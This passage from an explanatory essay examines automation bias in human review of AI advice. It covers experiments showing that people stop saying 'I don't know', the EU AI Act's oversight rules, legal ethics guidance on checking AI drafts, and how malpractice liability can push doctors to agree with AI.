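Reviewers may check AI advice more carefully when their own results depend on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know" and were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

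When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, overreliance on the AI fell but did not disappear. People asked for and followed its advice less, were right more often and declined to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

The participants were members of the public, and all the advice was wrong, so anyone who became more suspicious of the AI did better. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could make people reject good advice. Professionals also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes already. A hospital or law firm has the harder problem of rewarding people for finding errors when it can see only a fraction of them.

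### Professional duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI and mentions automation bias by name. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices, as well as tools that help judges research the law. Research tools for private lawyers usually fall outside this category.

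The EU AI Act's requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 14 covers what reviewers know and what the software lets them do, but it doesn't set a detection rate they have to reach. Awareness alone may not help much, since even the AI-trained doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse with flawed advice. A developer could display a warning about automation bias on every screen without giving reviewers more time to check anything.

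The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, and how much they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

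This is a sensible way to save time, but the opinion doesn't specify how large the test should be, and finding no errors in a small test proves little. The new contracts may also be longer or more unusual than the ones in the test.

The opinion's advice on fees affects a lawyer's incentive to check AI drafts. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent reviewing a draft but not for the time the AI saved. Under a fixed fee, every hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit.

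Some judges have added to lawyers' general duty to check their filings. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked any text it produced. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule that year but decided against it in 2024. A certificate may remind lawyers to check and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance afterward. But lawyers already vouch for a filing when they sign it, and in the Kansas case five lawyers signed without catching the errors.

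### How liability can reward agreement

The threat of a lawsuit can discourage doctors from overruling an AI that is wrong, even though it should make them more careful. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

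Earlier experiments in the United States support the same conclusion. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. They also note that in some countries court-appointed experts decide these questions, and experts might judge a physician's disagreement with an AI differently.

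Jurors in the mock trials saw only cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the AI and the AI turned out to be right. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, the patient is healthy and nobody sues. Suppose a radiologist is 98% sure that each of 1,000 AI flags is false, and 98% of them are. Dismissing them all would miss 20 patients with disease. If two of them sued and juries behaved as in the experiment, the radiologist would probably lose at least one case. Ordering another scan for all 1,000 patients would avoid that risk at no expense to the radiologist, but 980 patients would get a scan they didn't need.

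Liability can also reward agreeing with the AI when it finds nothing. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a cancer, the AI's negative result helps the radiologist's defense. A radiologist who looks further and finds the cancer helps the patient but gains no legal protection, because there is no injury to sue over. The legal incentive to look further is weakest for omission errors, which reviewers already find hardest to catch.

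Jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This safeguard is easy to apply and corrects a misunderstanding. In the breast screening example from the first section, only 36 of 534 flagged scans showed a cancer. A juror who doesn't know this may think the radiologist ignored near-certain evidence.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would reduce the pressure to order unnecessary scans whenever an AI flags something. But if they also protected doctors who accepted wrong advice without checking it, they would remove one reason to check. Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the risk of liability has some effect, at least on the public.

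A narrower rule could protect doctors who can show that they examined the case themselves, whether or not they agreed with the AI. Bettelheim reports that Michael Bernstein, who led the mock jury research, and his colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. A diagnosis recorded before the AI's answer appears would be good evidence of such a check. Doctors would still need time for the check, and if the rule required only a record, they might enter a hurried diagnosis just for legal protection.

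Courts punish lawyers for citing invented cases, which opponents and judges can find quickly, so lawyers have a strong reason to run a citation checker. They are much less likely to be penalized for omitting a good argument that the AI missed, because the other side has no reason to mention it.
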